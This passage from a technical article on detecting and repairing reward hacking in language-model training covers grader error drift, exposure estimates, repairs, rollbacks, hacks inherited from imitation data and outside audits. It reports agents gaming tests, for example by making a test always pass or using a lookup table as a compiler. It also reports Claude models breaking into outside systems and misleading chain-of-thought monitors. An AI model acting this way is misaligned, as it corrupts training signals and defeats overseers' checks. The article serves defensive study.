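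False alarms matter too, because they can outnumber correct flags when hacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 rollouts contain a hack, and a monitor flags 60% of those and 1% of the honest ones. It raises 1,059 flags, but only 60 are right. Grouping the flags by environment helps, because a hack tends to recur in the same environment while false alarms are more scattered. Gupta and Joshi describe a detector that improved when it compared ten rollouts at a time. Its macro-F1, a score out of 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.45 to 0.63 on synthetic hacks by coding agents. On hacks that lay in the meaning of the code, it stayed between 0 and 0.4.

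The policy's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a report on four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic described running the transcripts through its new monitors. The monitors that relied on the chain of thought would have missed the most worrying incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the target was a simulation. A team could run one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that reads only the actions, and investigate when they disagree.

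### Measuring the grader's errors again

A release gate measures the grader's error rates on outputs from the starting policy. Those rates can change during training even if nobody touches the grader. Suppose wrong attempts fall into several types, that type k makes up a share s_k of them, and that the grader accepts a share a_k of that type. The false-positive rate is then

$$\rho^+ = \sum_k s_k a_k.$$

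A judge might accept 90% of wrong answers that open with a certain phrase but only 1% of other wrong answers. If 1% of wrong answers open with the phrase, the judge's false-positive rate is about 1.9%. If training raises that share to 30%, the false-positive rate rises to 27.7%. This increase comes entirely from the change in the policy, since the judge's acceptance rate for each kind of wrong answer, a_k, has stayed the same.

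Gupta and Joshi review two runs in which rewards became less accurate during training. In one, the policy's own majority vote served as the reference answer. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. In the other, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria it newly counted as met, the share it got wrong grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Gupta and Joshi call this drift a hypothesis for checkers with a trusted reference answer. In Zhang's experiment with weak Python tests, false positives did not grow. The measurement is still worth repeating, since it is also useful to know that errors are not increasing.

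In each round, a person can label a fresh sample of accepted and rejected rollouts without seeing the verdicts. A hundred accepted rollouts are enough to detect a rise from 2% to 10% in the share that are wrong, but a rise from 2% to 4% could easily be chance. To detect smaller changes, the team has to pool several rounds or concentrate on suspicious tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhang's experiment, grading 16 attempts per task beforehand predicted which tests would reward wrong programs, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives.

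### Confirming a finding and estimating exposure

Zarov and colleagues confirmed each finding against the raw event logs before repairing anything. An extracted record may be incomplete, and a signature can match harmless text. Whoever confirms a finding should be able to identify which action the grader rewarded and explain why.

The next step is to estimate the exposure, meaning how much of the training the fault affected. Counting the affected rollouts can understate it. In the Avalon case described earlier, the 24 of 66 sessions that turned to GitHub earned an average reward of 0.58, against 0.05 for the others. They were 36% of the sessions but earned about 87% of the reward, and they raised the environment's average to 0.24, nearly five times the average for the other sessions.

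An exposure estimate also depends on a complete list of rollouts to search. After its security incidents, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That scan relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August 2026 while assembling material for an outside investigator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

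The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including transcripts from reinforcement learning environments. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding the known cases is a useful check on any such search, though four is a small number to test it with.

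The team should also plot how often the behaviour occurs at each stage of the run. If it becomes more common, training is probably rewarding it. Anthropic used this test to look for the origin of the biased reasoning in its incidents. The rate did not increase during its training runs, which suggests that the environments were not directly encouraging it.

### Pausing the run and fixing the cause

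Whether to pause the run depends on the four severity questions. Often the team can suspend one environment and let the others continue, which has little effect on the run if there are more than a hundred others. The team should suspend it quickly if the training mix adjusts automatically. The Avalon run, for example, sampled environments according to how fast their scores were changing. Under such a rule, a spreading hack looks like rapid learning, so the broken environment could be sampled more often.

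The two best-documented Avalon repairs show why the first fix often fails. When later commits were removed from the version history, agents just went to GitHub instead. The fix that lasted was the network rules described earlier.

Blocking the lookup table that stood in for a C compiler also took several attempts. The table still matched all 518 test programs after Zarov and colleagues changed their names and spacing, and it failed on most of them only when the team also changed the tokens. A table that identified programs by something deeper than their tokens might still work. The team describes generating new test programs for every build as the complete fix, because an agent can't store their outputs in advance.

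Hacks changed form in a similar way in tasks that require building a program from scratch. After the "Rust" server that started Python, the team found a Go parser that contained a copied library under a new package name, a C compiler that produced programs that called `gcc` when they ran, and a Python version of `git` that used an existing tool for merges. Banning Python interpreters would not have prevented any of these three later hacks.

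A simple way to check a repair is to watch the average reward afterwards. If hacking supplied most of the reward, the average should fall sharply, in the GitHub case from 0.24 towards 0.05. If it hardly moves, that suggests the model is still hacking the reward in another way.

Looking for the cause of flagged behaviour is safer than just penalising it. Redwood Research warns that selecting against observed hacking may only push a model towards hacks that the monitor misses. Anthropic doesn't train directly against its training monitors, and it responds to hacks by fixing the incorrect reward or the weakness in the environment. It also keeps three sets of cases separate. It doesn't use its monitors and audits while developing a fix. Instead, it writes a small, fixed evaluation that recreates the problem and uses that to improve the fix. Any new training data comes from a third set. If the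 monitors and audits then stop finding the behaviour, that is better evidence that the fix worked than if the team had tuned it against them.

### Regression tests and honest work

Every confirmed exploit should become a regression test, paired with an honest submission. For the compiler task, the stored table should score close to 0, and the best honest compiler should keep its score of 289. The team also needs to repeat the search for exploits, because reward code that rejects the old ones may still accept new ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers trained to reject a list of tokens that had fooled it. In later reinforcement learning, false positives fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, but a new search found other tokens that fooled judges trained this way 9% to 31% of the time.

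Repairs can block legitimate work, as some of the Avalon checks did. Zarov and colleagues advise measuring false alarms in real rollouts and re-evaluating every decision to block instead of storing it.

Repeating a tampering check on each call can greatly reduce the number of honest sessions that lose their grade to false alarms. Suppose that the check wrongly fires on 2% of calls, independently, and that an honest session makes 50 calls. If one alarm blocks the session permanently, 64% of honest sessions are blocked. If the environment repeats the check on each call, only the 2% whose last call triggers it lose their grade.

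Making a grader harder to exploit doesn't have to reduce how often agents solve tasks honestly. Gupta and Joshi report a project on tool-using agents in which repairs cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success unchanged. A team can check whether its own repair does the same by comparing the rates of honest success before and after.

### Rollback and data removal

A policy may keep attempting an exploit after the team repairs the environment. To choose a checkpoint to restart from, the team can run the saved checkpoints in the repaired environment and count how often each one attempts the exploit. If the attempts begin between steps 100 and 150, the checkpoint from step 100 is the natural choice.

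A rollback is hard to justify for a rare, harmless habit, and easier to justify for tampering or for a hack that supplied much of the reward. Training against the behaviour takes fewer resources. During the development of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added environments that tempt the model to gain extra access or destroy things in its way, and penalise it if it does. These environments give no reward for completing the task, so the model earns nothing by misbehaving covertly. Some start after the misbehaviour has happened and train the model to admit it. Redwood's warning still applies to any training against a known behaviour, so a team that does this needs held-out tests.

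The team also has to trace where the affected rollouts were used. If another model was trained to imitate them, rolling back the first model won't fix the second.

### Hacking inherited from training data

Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate recorded solutions from a stronger model. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens if a few of those recordings contain hacks. The task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file for the solution and another with the test, and it can edit both. The training reward comes from the test, including any edits the model made, while a hidden check compares the expression with the original problem.

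OpenAI's o4-mini supplied about 16,000 solutions. It sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, for example by making the test always return "true". The researchers followed common practice and kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. About 1.2% of these (nearly 190) were hacks. The filter could not remove them because a successful hack, by definition, passes the test.

Without the recordings, two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained the other six on the recordings before reinforcement learning. All six still started reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero, but within 100 steps two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were hacking often. Their rates peaked at 80% to 90%, and they became worse at the real task. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, so the result depends heavily on the model.

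A checkpoint that almost never attempts an exploit can still be prepared to learn it quickly if the loophole stays open, so a low starting rate alone doesn't make it safe to roll back to.

The models also seem to have learned their method of hacking from the recordings. After imitation and reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model hacked almost entirely by disabling the test. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to hack without the recordings always changed the target number instead. If an unusual hack appears early and always in the same form, an auditor should therefore search the imitation data for it.

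Khalifa and colleagues also trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 recordings, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. All three models started hacking earlier when the share of hacks was higher. In Llama-3.2-3B, the hacking rate eventually reached about 80% with all three shares.

Filtering the recordings by the true result instead of the test was the remedy that worked. Nobody has a perfect check for real coding data, but rerunning each solution in a clean sandbox with the original tests would remove hacks that edit the tests, though not solutions that exploit weak tests. Reading a random sample of recordings also helps. If 1.2% of them contain hacks, a sample of 100 has a 70% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 250 has a 95% chance. Anthropic also runs its training monitor on data used for imitation.

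### Writing the postmortem

A postmortem should give the dates and steps affected, the exposure, the cause, the reason earlier checks missed it, and the evidence that the repair worked. It should also separate what the team observed from what it inferred. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In a later report, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong because it was based on what the model had said about its own beliefs. The company also published the full transcript of the most serious incident so that others could check the new account.

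Publishing the bugs found in an open environment is useful because every team that trains on an unrepaired copy has the same bugs. Zarov and colleagues, for example, name the public task sets in which they found leaks, such as SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench V2.

### Outside audit

An outside auditor can't rely on a company's summary of its own audits. The version records described earlier help, but they don't show what went wrong or what the team did about it.

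| What the auditor wants to know | Records needed |
|---|---|
| What did the run train on? | Every environment and version, with the number of episodes at each stage |
| What did the reward code read and return? | Exact inputs, verdicts and reward components for rollouts that the auditor picks |
| Would it return the same score today? | The grader and its test image in a form that still runs |
| How often was it wrong? | Labelled samples from the start to the end of training |
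| What did the team find? | All findings and fixes, including dismissed flags and the reasons |
| What remains in the model? | Checkpoints from before and after each repair, and a list of datasets that reused the rollouts |

The auditor should draw the sample from a complete list of episodes. If the company chooses the examples, it could unintentionally leave out the faulty ones, as happened in Anthropic's first scan.

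That investigation also offers a model for giving outside evaluators access. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. It is about the security incidents, not reward code in general.

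Outside audits are about to become more common in the United States. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed a White House accord on AI safety. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe its commitments as voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the accord calls for outside assessments, an independent board committee, and internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, but that the announcement included no means of enforcement.

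*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

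None of these reported commitments mentions reward code, training environments or rollouts. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a call for controls to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could test for such access on a finished model without inspecting the graders. But rewarding an agent for getting around its sandbox can produce this behaviour, so the wording could also cover an audit of the reward.

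Much will depend on the auditors' contracts and on the January standards, which the companies write themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai heads a firm that sells such assessments. For reward code, a useful minimum would be giving auditors the right to choose a stratified sample of grader inputs and rerun the grader on them.
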